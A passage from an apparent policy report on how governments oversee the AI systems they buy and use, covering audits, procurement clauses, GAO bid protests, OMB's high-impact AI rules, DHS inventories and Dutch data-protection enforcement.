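Auditors can work from a sample, but it has to be large. If 5% of a system's decisions are wrong, auditors need about 1,800 randomly chosen cases to estimate that rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. An equally precise estimate for disabled claimants requires about 1,800 cases from disabled claimants alone. To do this for all 14 of the newer models at the tax office, the Australian auditors would have had to redo about 25,000 cases, even without looking at any subgroup.

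An experiment in Brazil provides some direct evidence that audits work better on money than on the quality of public services. It temporarily raised some municipalities' risk of an audit by about 20 percentage points. *Audit Risk and Rent Extraction* (2018), by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig, reports fewer irregularities in purchasing, but no sign of better health care or closer compliance with the rules of the country's main cash benefit. The problems an auditor of government AI needs to catch are much more like a wrongly run benefit than like theft.

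The Indonesian and Brazilian audits also deterred people who knew they were doing wrong. An official may not know that a model is biased, and fear of an audit can't deter an error the official is unaware of, though it could persuade the official to test the model before launch. The threats that worked on Brazilian mayors are also weaker for agency officials, because buying a poor model is rarely a crime and voters don't elect the head of a tax agency.

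The Gujarat reforms should transfer more easily, because the conflict of interest is the same. An agency that picks and pays the firm assessing its AI, or lets the vendor do so, gives that firm a reason to be lenient. An audit office could assign assessors at random, pay them from a central fund and have a second team repeat some of the tests. The second team would need the same version of the model and the same data as the first, and the agency would have to secure both in its purchase contract with the vendor.

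## Control through government purchasing

A purchase contract can set rules for an AI system as well as give auditors access to the model. The agency may sign it before any regulator has heard of the system. Before signing, the agency can ask for terms it would struggle to get later, because the vendor still wants the sale.

A contract also avoids some of the obstacles that stop one public body from enforcing rules against another. The vendor is normally a company, so it has no sovereign immunity, and an agency can withhold payment without asking the White House to settle a dispute. But the contract mainly restrains the vendor. If the software works as promised, the vendor has not broken the contract, even if the agency uses the software to harass people.

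### Writing the rules into the contract

A state buying an AI agent to check unemployment claims for fraud could use the contract to control it. The specification, which describes what the vendor must deliver, could limit how many honest claimants the agent flags and require it to log every step. Testing rights would let the state run old claims through the agent before paying for it, and again whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. Data terms would settle whether the vendor may train other products on claimants' files and who keeps the logs when the contract ends. The contract could also set a deadline for reporting faults and let the state switch the agent off without paying for the remaining years.

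Control through purchasing requires no new law, but the buyer has to know what to ask for. An agency can entirely miss the chance to use this control if it builds its own system or if a vendor adds AI to software the agency already uses.

Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies make policy when they buy machine-learning systems, usually without realising it. A system's design includes choices about goals, values and acceptable risk, and it replaces judgments that officials used to make case by case. If the agency treats the purchase as routine, the vendor makes those choices, with no public participation and no record of the reasons.

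Suppose the state's fraud-checking agent reviews 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are fraudulent. On a strict setting, it catches 1,600 of the frauds but also flags 4,900 honest people. On a lenient setting, it catches 1,000 frauds and flags 980 honest people. Someone has to make the political decision of whether catching 600 more frauds is worth investigating 3,920 more honest claimants. If nobody at the agency asks about the setting, the agency will get whatever default the vendor chose.

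Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to make such choices using the methods of administrative law, including expert deliberation, stated reasons and public input. They also want systems designed so that officials can see and challenge the important settings. Consulting the public on every software purchase might be too slow, so an agency could consult only on systems that affect people's rights. Publishing the exact fraud threshold might help fraudsters, but the agency could publish the number of honest people it expects to flag without revealing what triggers a flag.

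### How a bid protest works

Losing or excluded bidders can already challenge how a federal agency awarded a contract by filing a bid protest, a fast and fairly effective process. GAO hears these protests under the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984. Companies can also go to the Court of Federal Claims, and SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report* notes that many do.

A company can protest the terms of a request for proposals before the competition ends, as a small Pennsylvania business did in GAO's *Cinteot, Inc* (2026). The more familiar protest comes from a losing bidder, as in GAO's *Reliance Test & Technology* (2026), where a Florida company challenged the award of a contract to an Alabama rival.

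A losing bidder generally has ten days to file a protest after learning the grounds for it, but a different timetable applies if the agency must first explain its decision in a debriefing. GAO tells the agency about the protest within a day. The agency then has 30 days to send GAO a report with the relevant documents, and the bidder has ten days to respond. GAO considers whether the agency followed the law and its announced criteria, and whether any mistake hurt the bidder's chances. It must decide within 100 days of the filing.

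The company's biggest advantage is an automatic pause, which it gets without having to persuade a judge that it will probably win. If it protests before the award, the agency generally can't award the contract until GAO decides. After an award, the agency must stop work if GAO notifies it of the protest within ten days of the award, or within five days of a required debriefing. Senior officials can override the pause, but they must justify this in writing, for example by citing urgent and compelling circumstances.

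GAO can only recommend a remedy, such as evaluating the bids again, but it reported in November 2026 that agencies had fully implemented all of its bid-protest recommendations in the 2026 fiscal year. Agencies carried out only 77% of its audit recommendations within five years. The difference is partly because re-evaluating some bids is easier than reforming a department. But bid protests also have advantages over audits, such as a short deadline, a motivated opponent and a contract that usually can't go ahead in the meantime.

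The system still depends on GAO being open. GAO stopped handling protests during the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025, when 249 cases were in progress, and extended the deadlines by up to 43 days.

Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) gives the figures for five fiscal years:

| Fiscal year | Cases filed | Decided on the merits | Sustained | Effectiveness rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
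| 2021 | 1,897 | 581 | 85 (15%) | 48% |
| 2022 | 1,658 | 455 | 59 (13%) | 51% |
| 2023 | 2,025 | 608 | 188 (31%) | 57% |
| 2024 | 1,803 | 386 | 61 (16%) | 52% |
| 2025 | 1,688 | 380 | 53 (14%) | 52% |

A sustained protest is one that GAO upholds. Bradley's *Inside GAO's 2025 Bid Protest Report* (2025) explains that the effectiveness rate also counts cases in which the agency voluntarily took corrective action. GAO closed 1,737 cases in 2025, so protesters got some relief in about 900 of them, and in roughly 850 of those the agency acted before GAO ruled. Protesters who get relief may still not win the contract, because the agency can re-evaluate the bids and choose the same winner. The 2023 figures are unusually high because one large purchase produced many of that year's protests.

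Bid protests filed with the GAO have fallen 39% since 2016, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*. Covington's *GAO's Annual Bid Protest Report* (2025) suggests that the most recent drop occurred because the government awarded fewer contracts after it overhauled purchasing in early 2025. Congress has still worried about frivolous protests, and the 2026 defense act includes a "loser pays" provision that would penalise some unsuccessful protesters. However, *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025), an article by three lawyers in Washington Technology, found no wave of frivolous cases in the figures.

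### Who cannot protest

The law allows only actual or prospective bidders with a direct economic interest in a contract to protest it. If an agency buys a faulty fraud detector, the company that came second can get the contract paused within days, but the claimants whom the detector will wrongly accuse can't protest.

A rival bidder will sometimes protect claimants by accident. If the specification required a test for bias and the winner skipped it, the loser has good reason to protest. But if the agency forgot to require the test, the loser probably saved money by leaving it out too and won't object. A rival also has to protest near the time of the award, before the system has decided any claims, whereas claimants may discover a fault only after months of use.

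AI has started to affect bidders as well as citizens. *The Live, Dangerous, Lopsided Experiment of AI in Government* (Revolving Door Project, 2026) mentions a contractor that is suing the Army, alleging that AI hallucinations (false statements generated by a model) caused the Army to pass it over for a $450 million contract. The allegation may be wrong, but the company has an established way to challenge the decision and a lot of money at stake. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars in benefits to a similar error may not be able to afford a lawyer.

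Giving claimants the same automatic pause would go too far, because one person could delay a system that helps thousands. A more practical reform would let a recognised body, such as a state ombudsman or a disability organisation, protest when an agency buys a high-impact system without the required safeguards. GAO could keep its 100-day limit and dismiss weak cases early.

### The October 2026 clause

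On 19 October 2026, a standard AI clause took effect for purchases through the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs many of the contracts that other federal agencies buy from. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation" from its own purchasing rules, which let it act before completing a formal rulemaking. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers, who sign and manage government contracts, could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts.

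The clause applies when the government buys a product that handles government data and has a large language model as a material feature. Large language models are the technology behind chatbots and most current agents. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a law firm alert, lists agentic systems among the products covered. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was broader and told contracting officers to insert the clause in contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" generally. The final version would therefore not cover a simple scoring model like the one in Allegheny County, even if a federal agency bought one through GSA. Agencies have used scoring models longer than any other kind of AI to rank and select people.

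Vendors must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a material change that makes a model significantly more biased, weakens its safeguards or degrades its performance. In that time, an AI agent that processes 1,000 claims a day could handle 7,000 before the agency hears about the change. The vendor also makes the initial decision about whether a change is serious enough to report.

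For this reason, the government's right to run its own tests may be more useful than the notice. The clause lets the government run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends the clause's structure to private buyers because it combines notice of a model change with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. An agency still needs people who can design a good test, and GSA can't supply such people through a contract clause.

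The government can also suspend use of a model at any time. If it ends a contract because of the vendor's failings, the vendor may have to pay some of the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the order's value. On a $4 million order, the vendor would pay at most $1 million, and a difficult replacement could cost more.

GSA revised the clause twice, in response to comments from industry, academics and civil-liberties groups:

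- The June draft made the clause's requirements reach companies throughout the supply chain, including developers "who may not be party to the prime contract", as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, put it. The final version limits the duty to pass on its terms to subcontractors that handle government data, and partly exempts open-source components.
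- GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", which a 2025 executive order requires agencies to apply when they buy models. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and to have it acknowledge uncertainty.
- The June draft let the government suspend a model until the vendor had fixed performance problems. The final version doesn't tie suspension to a fault.
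- By June, GSA had added protection for trade secrets and a chance for vendors to fix problems before termination, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

Most of these changes favour vendors, but the wider power to suspend favours the government. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the clause altogether. Will (2026) reports in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the removal of most of the bias language with "Hallelujah". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation still worried about the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could use the vague phrase to reject a vendor whose model gives answers they dislike. This is a real danger when one official can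 both decide what counts as ideological and suspend the model.

The contracting officer enforces the clause and receives the 72-hour notice. The clause does not appear to require anyone to tell an inspector general, Congress or the people affected. A contracting officer may hesitate to suspend a system that colleagues rely on. The clause protects the government's data well against the vendor, but citizens' protection from the government depends mostly on other rules, such as the safeguards that agencies must apply to high-impact AI.

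Even as a control on vendors, the clause has limits. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), the memo that GSA later updated to include the clause, is addressed to GSA's own contracting offices. An agency that buys directly from a vendor may therefore not have to use the clause. GSA could also withdraw it as easily as it issued it. An agency that wanted lasting protection would have to put the same terms in its own contracts.

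### Can a supplier restrain the government?

So far the government has set the limits. When the AI company Anthropic tried to set limits for the Pentagon, the Pentagon responded by restricting the use of Anthropic's models throughout its supply chain.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In later negotiations over the military's use of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defense contractors doing Pentagon work. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)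 sets out this history.

Each side has a serious argument about who should set the limits. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a software company, and a military that needs a vendor's permission for lawful operations has given that vendor some control over them. On the other hand, a company is normally free to refuse work it considers dangerous. Permitting "all lawful purposes" also gives citizens little protection where the law does not yet cover what AI makes possible, plausibly including cheap analysis of bulk data about ordinary people.

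In court, Anthropic argued that the designation was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution. The Pentagon had relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic challenged them in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to conclude that continuing to build Claude into its systems posed a national-security risk covered by the law. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The panel delayed the ruling's effect, and Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

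The rulings concern what the government may do to a supplier after a disagreement about limits on use. They don't stop a supplier from asking for such limits or an agency from accepting them, but they affect how much a supplier risks by asking. Losing one customer is an ordinary commercial risk, whereas the designation also affects Anthropic's business with other defense contractors. A smaller company might give up its limits to avoid being designated. A benefits agency would probably find a designation harder to justify, since the appeals court's reasoning depended on national security.

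Purchasing rules may weaken suppliers' limits further. GSA released its first draft clause after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic", as Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* calls it. According to Wiley, the final clause overrides a vendor's own policies or terms of service where they conflict. That makes sense for a hidden term that lets a vendor reuse taxpayers' data, but the clause could also override a vendor's ban on a harmful use.

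On this evidence, a supplier's restrictions are a weak safeguard for citizens. They last only while the supplier can afford to keep them and the government can't easily buy elsewhere. Each company also chooses its own restrictions, and a different company might use them to protect its profits. A legislature that wants to stop an agency from using AI for mass surveillance should forbid it by law, which would bind the agency whichever vendor it chose.

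### What checking purchases costs

All these controls take time, and a field experiment in Pakistan shows that checking purchases can cost more than it saves. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (2021), by Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best and colleagues, reports the experiment, which they ran with the government of Punjab and about 600 of its purchasing officers. The officers bought ordinary supplies, such as paper and printer toner, for public offices. A separate government accounting office had to approve the spending before a supplier could be paid. The accounting office was meant to prevent waste and corruption, but it could delay approval or keep asking for more documents.

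Bandiera and colleagues randomly divided the officers into four groups. One group got more autonomy, including more cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of the documents the accounting office could demand. Another could earn bonuses for getting good value for money. A third got both, and the fourth carried on as before. The researchers collected detailed descriptions of the goods, so they could compare the prices of similar items and check that officers weren't just buying cheaper varieties.

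Autonomy alone cut prices by about 9% without reducing quality, while bonuses had little effect on average. Autonomy saved the most where an officer's accounting office tended to hold up approvals until the end of the financial year, and bonuses worked where the office approved purchases promptly. This makes sense, because a bonus can't do much to lower prices when suppliers charge extra for the risk of late payment.

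The Punjab experiment is evidence against routine prior approval by a slow office, but much weaker evidence about audits after the event. It is compatible with Olken's experiment in Indonesia, where the certainty of an audit reduced missing spending on roads, because Olken's auditors inspected the projects without having to approve each purchase first. The Punjab accounting office could delay purchases, and an official with that power over a buyer can misuse it or simply be slow.

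The fixed list of documents is probably the easiest part to copy for AI. A reviewer could require the vendor's test results, a sample log and the terms on model changes. The reviewer would then have a set number of days to approve or refuse the purchase. Reviewers could reserve detailed checks for systems that affect people's benefits, taxes or liberty, and let an agency buy a meeting transcriber with little review.

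Giving purchasing officers autonomy is riskier when they buy AI than when they buy printer toner. An office that buys bad toner finds out as soon as someone prints a page, and it suffers the consequences itself. A cheap fraud detector may look like good value for years, because it mostly harms the people it wrongly accuses and its price doesn't reflect that harm. An officer with wide discretion and a bonus for low prices would have good reason to leave testing out of the purchase.

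## How agencies supervise their own AI

GSA's contract clause binds vendors. The main AI rules for agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo numbered M-25-21 that OMB sent to agency heads on 3 April 2025. The memo replaced a Biden-era one and kept many of its safeguards for high-impact AI. It leaves nearly every decision about a system to the agency that wants to use it.

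Each agency's head names a chief AI officer, who must "champion" the agency's AI goals and also oversee its compliance with the rules. The officer may also hold another post, such as chief information officer, and could end up checking systems that their own office bought. The memo doesn't cover AI inside national-security systems. It also doesn't count software that only follows hand-written rules as AI, so it wouldn't cover a federal version of the benefits platforms that failed in Florida, Texas and California.

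### One system, from classification to publication

Suppose a federal agency wants a scoring model to pick out disability claims that may be fraudulent. The memo takes it through these steps:

| Step | What the memo requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Treat benefit-fraud detection as high-impact, unless an official explains in writing why this use is not | An agency official, whom the chief AI officer can overrule |
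| Testing | Tests before launch that reflect real use | The agency |
| Impact assessment | A written account of purpose, data, costs and effects on rights, with comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system | The agency's staff, including the reviewer |
| Risk acceptance | A signature | An agency official |
| Monitoring | Continuing tests and periodic human review, where feasible | The agency |
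| Appeal | Timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate | The agency, which may use its existing appeals process |
| Waiver | A written finding that a safeguard would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | The chief AI officer |
| Publication | An entry in the agency's public AI inventory, at least once a year | The agency |

The reviewer's comments go to the official who accepts the risk, who can sign off despite any objections. OMB encourages agencies to give this job to whoever is accountable for the programme's results. That person probably knows the work best but also has the most to gain from a prompt launch. The tests may not be independent either. If the vendor won't share its model, the agency can send the vendor test data and rely on the results it returns.

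An agency can temporarily avoid most of these steps by running the system as a pilot. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and its scale and duration must be limited, but the memo sets no maximum for either.

OMB receives the inventory and a report on each waiver, and it can ask for the agency's other records. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the safeguards, but the memo sets no penalty for continuing to use it. The memo also creates no rights for the public, so a claimant the model wrongly flagged probably couldn't sue just because the agency had skipped the assessment.

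### How a human decision-maker can remove the safeguards

The high-impact label applies only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action. The memo doesn't support a general rule that AI can't be a principal basis when an official makes the final decision, though agencies often reason this way. It states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, and the word "a" allows for a second principal basis, such as the official's own judgment.

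Suppose the fraud model scores 100,000 claims and sends the 1,000 most suspicious to investigators, who read every file carefully and clear 700 people. The investigators made the final decision in all 1,000 cases, but the model alone determined who faced an investigation, and nobody looked at the other 99,000 claims. An agency can exempt the model only if it considers the finding of fraud and ignores the choice to investigate.

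*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) makes a similar argument about the border towers that alert agents when they detect a person. DHS decided the towers are not high-impact because the AI "merely alerts" agents. Froude, an analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, replies that agents can't watch the whole border themselves, so the alerts determine where they go. This is persuasive because an agent's judgment on arrival can't undo the decision to send someone.

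The exemption for ELITE, a Palantir tool that extracts addresses from records such as warrants, is harder to judge. DHS says that immigration officers check the addresses before they act. The exemption is reasonable if they check properly. Otherwise, officers could go to a stranger's home because of a wrong address.

In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, suggested the easier test of whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. This test would be harder to evade, but it might also cover the search tool an official used to find the file. The Biden administration's test was whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than the first test but narrower than Friedler's and would clearly cover the fraud model.

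### What agencies reported for 2025

Agencies reported about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than the year before. Some of the growth came from changes in how agencies counted. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began to include research. The total leaves out the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, about 12% of the total. Agencies ruled that another 110 uses were not high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses of their kind are. DHS did this especially often. Its January inventory had 51 high-impact uses and 46 presumed high-impact uses that it had ruled were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026).

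Most existing uses kept their labels under the new test. Brookings, a think tank, matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that had carried the Biden administration's equivalent label, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it, while eight others gained one. More than half of the downgrades relied on the "principal basis" test, and nine involved law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. But this comparison can't show how agencies treated new systems, which had no earlier label.

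The entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation also lacked some of the required information about safeguards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it examined.

### The deadline of 3 April 2026

Agencies had one year to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems that lacked them. FedScoop, a news outlet that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* supports this summary:

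| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Said it had paused or ended every non-compliant use; listed one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal details |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four uses or moved them back to development |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed its monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
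| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
| General Services Administration | Said it had ended no uses; published an inventory without risk levels |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records-management system as not high-impact; had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory as not high-impact |
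| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Had identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no update and did not reply to FedScoop |

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) provides the best evidence that self-supervision can work. It had more high-impact AI uses than any other agency, including tools that help doctors read breast exams, and it withdrew some of them. But the public can see only that the department filled in the reporting fields, not how good the tests were.

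The Energy Department may simply have corrected an overcautious label, since an office assistant like Copilot is rarely a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. But it changed the label just as the label began to require work. Unless an agency explains such a change, outsiders can't tell whether it was fixing a mistake or avoiding the work.

Waivers were rare. The Department of Energy had one for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which should not have needed it because the department had already labelled the tool as not high-impact. The memo may discourage waivers by making them more trouble than relabelling a system as not high-impact. A waiver requires a risk assessment, a report to OMB within 30 days and a new certification every year, whereas an official who decides that a system isn't high-impact has to notify the chief AI officer in writing. The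 agency is supposed to publish a summary of either decision.

DHS, one of the five silent departments, posted an update in July. It had been through a long partial shutdown but had also had a year's notice. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes several odd changes. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had published. ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", which exempts it from most safeguards, even though the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also disclosed that it had been using a translation tool since June 2025, although it had listed the tool in January as not yet deployed.

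Some of the changes were improvements. TSA reclassified a screening tool as high-impact. ICE retired its "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated people in immigration proceedings from one to five on their risk of absconding. ICE may have retired it because of the deadline or because it didn't work well.

### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify is a phone app that ICE officers use to identify people. It sends images of faces, fingerprints and identity documents to matching systems that CBP runs. ICE started using the app on 20 May 2025, and the public learned of it five weeks later, when the news site 404 Media published leaked emails. One email told officers to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

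DHS had reviewed the app's effect on privacy in February 2025, but only with a threshold analysis, a screening form used to determine whether a system needs a full privacy assessment. The form indicated that the app needed one, but privacy officers at ICE and CBP then decided that existing paperwork was sufficient. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, objected in a coalition letter that ICE had never assessed the app itself. DHS policy on mobile apps treats the form as a first step, not as final approval, according to Biometric Update's *ICE's use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*. The officers who cleared the app worked for the two agencies that wanted it, and they appear to have gone against DHS's written policy.

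OMB's rules produced some useful information about Mobile Fortify, ICE's facial recognition app. DHS labelled the app high-impact, and its January 2026 inventory gave the first official confirmation that the technology came from NEC, as Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reported. The inventory also showed that after eight months of use, ICE had not finished the app's impact assessment, monitoring, fail-safe or appeals process. OMB's memo M-25-21 requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys a high-impact system. But it also gave agencies until April 2026 to document their safeguards, so ICE could argue that it wasn't late.

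In February 2026 GAO found that DHS's AI inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The inventory could be complete while safeguards were unfinished, because an agency can fill in a field by entering "in progress". In the June version of the inventory, posted in July, DHS answered that Mobile Fortify now had "sufficient monitoring protocols", but it gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE stated that it doesn't train, test or evaluate the models behind the app.

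Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the inventory doesn't let the public assess the risks of particular systems. This can be true even if GAO is also right, because GAO checked whether the information was there, not whether it was informative. Part of the problem is OMB's form. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies answer most of the safeguard questions by multiple choice. They report whether they tested a system, but not what the tests found. If a face-matching app gave the wrong name once in every 1,000 scans, 100,000 scans would misidentify about 100 people, and an agency could fill in the whole form without mentioning these errors.

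The department's inspector general found that the department had left 66 AI uses out of its public inventory without a formal justification, although its internal inventory listed them. OMB allows agencies to withhold an entry for legal reasons, such as an exemption from freedom-of-information law, but not to avoid embarrassment.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified in protecting privacy when agencies use AI. GAO recommended that OMB update the guidance or help agencies share what they had learned. OMB provided no comments.

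### A waiver for any rule

In September 2026 DHS gave its chief AI officer a much broader waiver power than the one in OMB's memo. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the officer can now waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its bans on particular uses, such as improper large-scale surveillance and tracking of individuals. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, said the waiver power means the directive's requirements aren't really rules. He pointed out that the privacy and civil-rights offices don't have to review a waiver and that a waiver has no expiry date.

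The directive requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy. OMB's conditions should therefore still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's own safeguards. But OMB's memo, M-25-21, contains no list of banned uses, so the requirement prevents the officer from waiving one of the department's bans only where some other law or policy prohibits the same use.

The ban on surveillance may soon matter for ICE, which the same month awarded a $125 million contract for services that would let it monitor a million people and try to predict crime and fraud. ICE says it will check any AI used under the contract against the directive. If it finds a conflict, the department's own chief AI officer could waive the rule.

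### The Pentagon's responsible-AI office

The Pentagon doesn't have to publish an AI inventory, so its internal checks matter more. It has had an office for the responsible use of AI since 2022. By February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department reported 378 AI uses at that time.

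That ratio makes the shortage look somewhat worse than it is, because the military services and defence agencies are supposed to apply the principles to their own systems, with guidance from the central office. But the office's position has weakened. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress, the chief digital and AI officer, who oversees this work, used to report directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense. Since August 2025 the officer has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. A new Pentagon strategy in January 2026 gave priority to speed.

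GAO recommended that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer address staffing needs and set clear roles for the group that discusses responsible-AI problems across the department. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier recommendations on similar issues.

### Canada and Britain

Canada makes departments complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a scored questionnaire, before they use software to make or support administrative decisions about people. The score puts the system at one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. As in the United States, the department answers the questions itself. In 2024, researchers at Western University in Ontario counted about 300 AI tools that the federal government had used or tried, when departments had published only around 20 assessments. Many of those tools made no decisions about individuals and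 did not need an assessment, so the gap overstates how often departments ignored the rule.

Britain made its register of algorithms mandatory for central departments in 2024. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The American inventories are far larger, partly because they include planned, pilot and retired systems, and partly because a law requires them. Canada's questionnaire gives more detail about each system than OMB's multiple-choice form does, but it covers only the systems that departments have put through it.

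### The case for self-supervision

Agencies still have good reasons to do much of this work themselves. VA doctors can judge whether a colonoscopy review tool is missing dangerous growths, while an outside reviewer would need months to learn how. Agencies can also act faster. OMB wants trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to accept risks so that useful systems don't wait for approval from above. Brookings found in interviews with government technologists that a risk-averse culture already slows adoption. The experiment with purchasing officers in Pakistan showed that a slow outside approver can cost more than it saves.

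Cost is a strong argument against outside review of most AI uses, but a weaker one against outside review of the high-impact uses. If an outside specialist spent a month on each of the 3,600 reported uses, the reviews would take 300 years of work. The 445 high-impact uses would take about 37 years of work, which a team of 37 could do in one year. That team would be small compared with the 13,800 people inspectors general employ. Finding the specialists could be harder than paying them. Brookings counted only 160 federal listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its report in April 2026, and an outside reviewer would compete with the agencies for the same people.

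A smaller outside check could start with the 110 AI uses that are presumed high-impact under OMB's memo but that agencies ruled were not. The reviewer would only have to decide whether each exemption was justified. One person spending a working day on each could finish in about five months.

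## Data protection and AI regulators acting against public bodies

The European Union already has outside reviewers that can do far more than check exemptions. Each member country has a data protection authority, which must by law be independent of the government. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, against ministries as well as companies. Software that scores, pays or investigates people nearly always uses their personal data, so the authority can examine most government AI without a separate AI law.

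A data protection authority can demand a ministry's records and inspect its premises. If it finds a violation, it can reprimand the ministry, order it to change its practices, or ban it from processing the data. A ban on processing claimants' files effectively stops a fraud model that needs those files to score them. The GDPR also provides for fines, but lets each country decide whether its authority can fine public bodies, and how much. These powers work best when an agency had no right to the data. A model that lawfully uses accurate data and still picks the wrong people is harder to challenge under a privacy law.

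### The Dutch tax office

The Dutch data protection authority acted against the country's Tax Administration three times in about two years. In 2020 it banned the tax office from including self-employed people's personal service numbers in their VAT numbers, according to Privacy-Web's *Boete Belastingdienst voor zwarte lijst FSV*. In 2021 it fined the office €2.75 million for how it had used the dual nationality of childcare allowance applicants, part of the wider childcare benefits affair. The authority called this "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

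The largest fine, €3.7 million, came in April 2022 and concerned the Dutch tax office's blacklist of suspected fraudsters. The list held 270,000 people, many wrongly labelled, according to Associated Press' *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). Thousands of employees could view it. The authority found six violations and fined each separately, including €1 million for the lack of any legal basis, according to Privacy-Web's *Kamerbrief handhavingsbesluit Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens FSV*. EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* also lists the tax office's failure to involve its own privacy officer early enough. A European agency can therefore be fined for a failure of self-supervision, whereas OMB's memo sets no penalty for skipping a reviewer.

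The Tax Administration decided not to appeal, according to Privacy-Web's *Belastingdienst gaat niet in beroep tegen AVG-boete*. It had little reason to, since the €3.7 million fine comes to less than €14 for each person on the list, and the authority addressed it to the finance minister, who can easily cover it. The fine is still large for a public body. Enforcement Tracker's *Dutch Tax and Customs Administration*, in a copy from June 2026, ranks it third among 398 fines in the public sector and education, but 99th among all 3,304 recorded fines.

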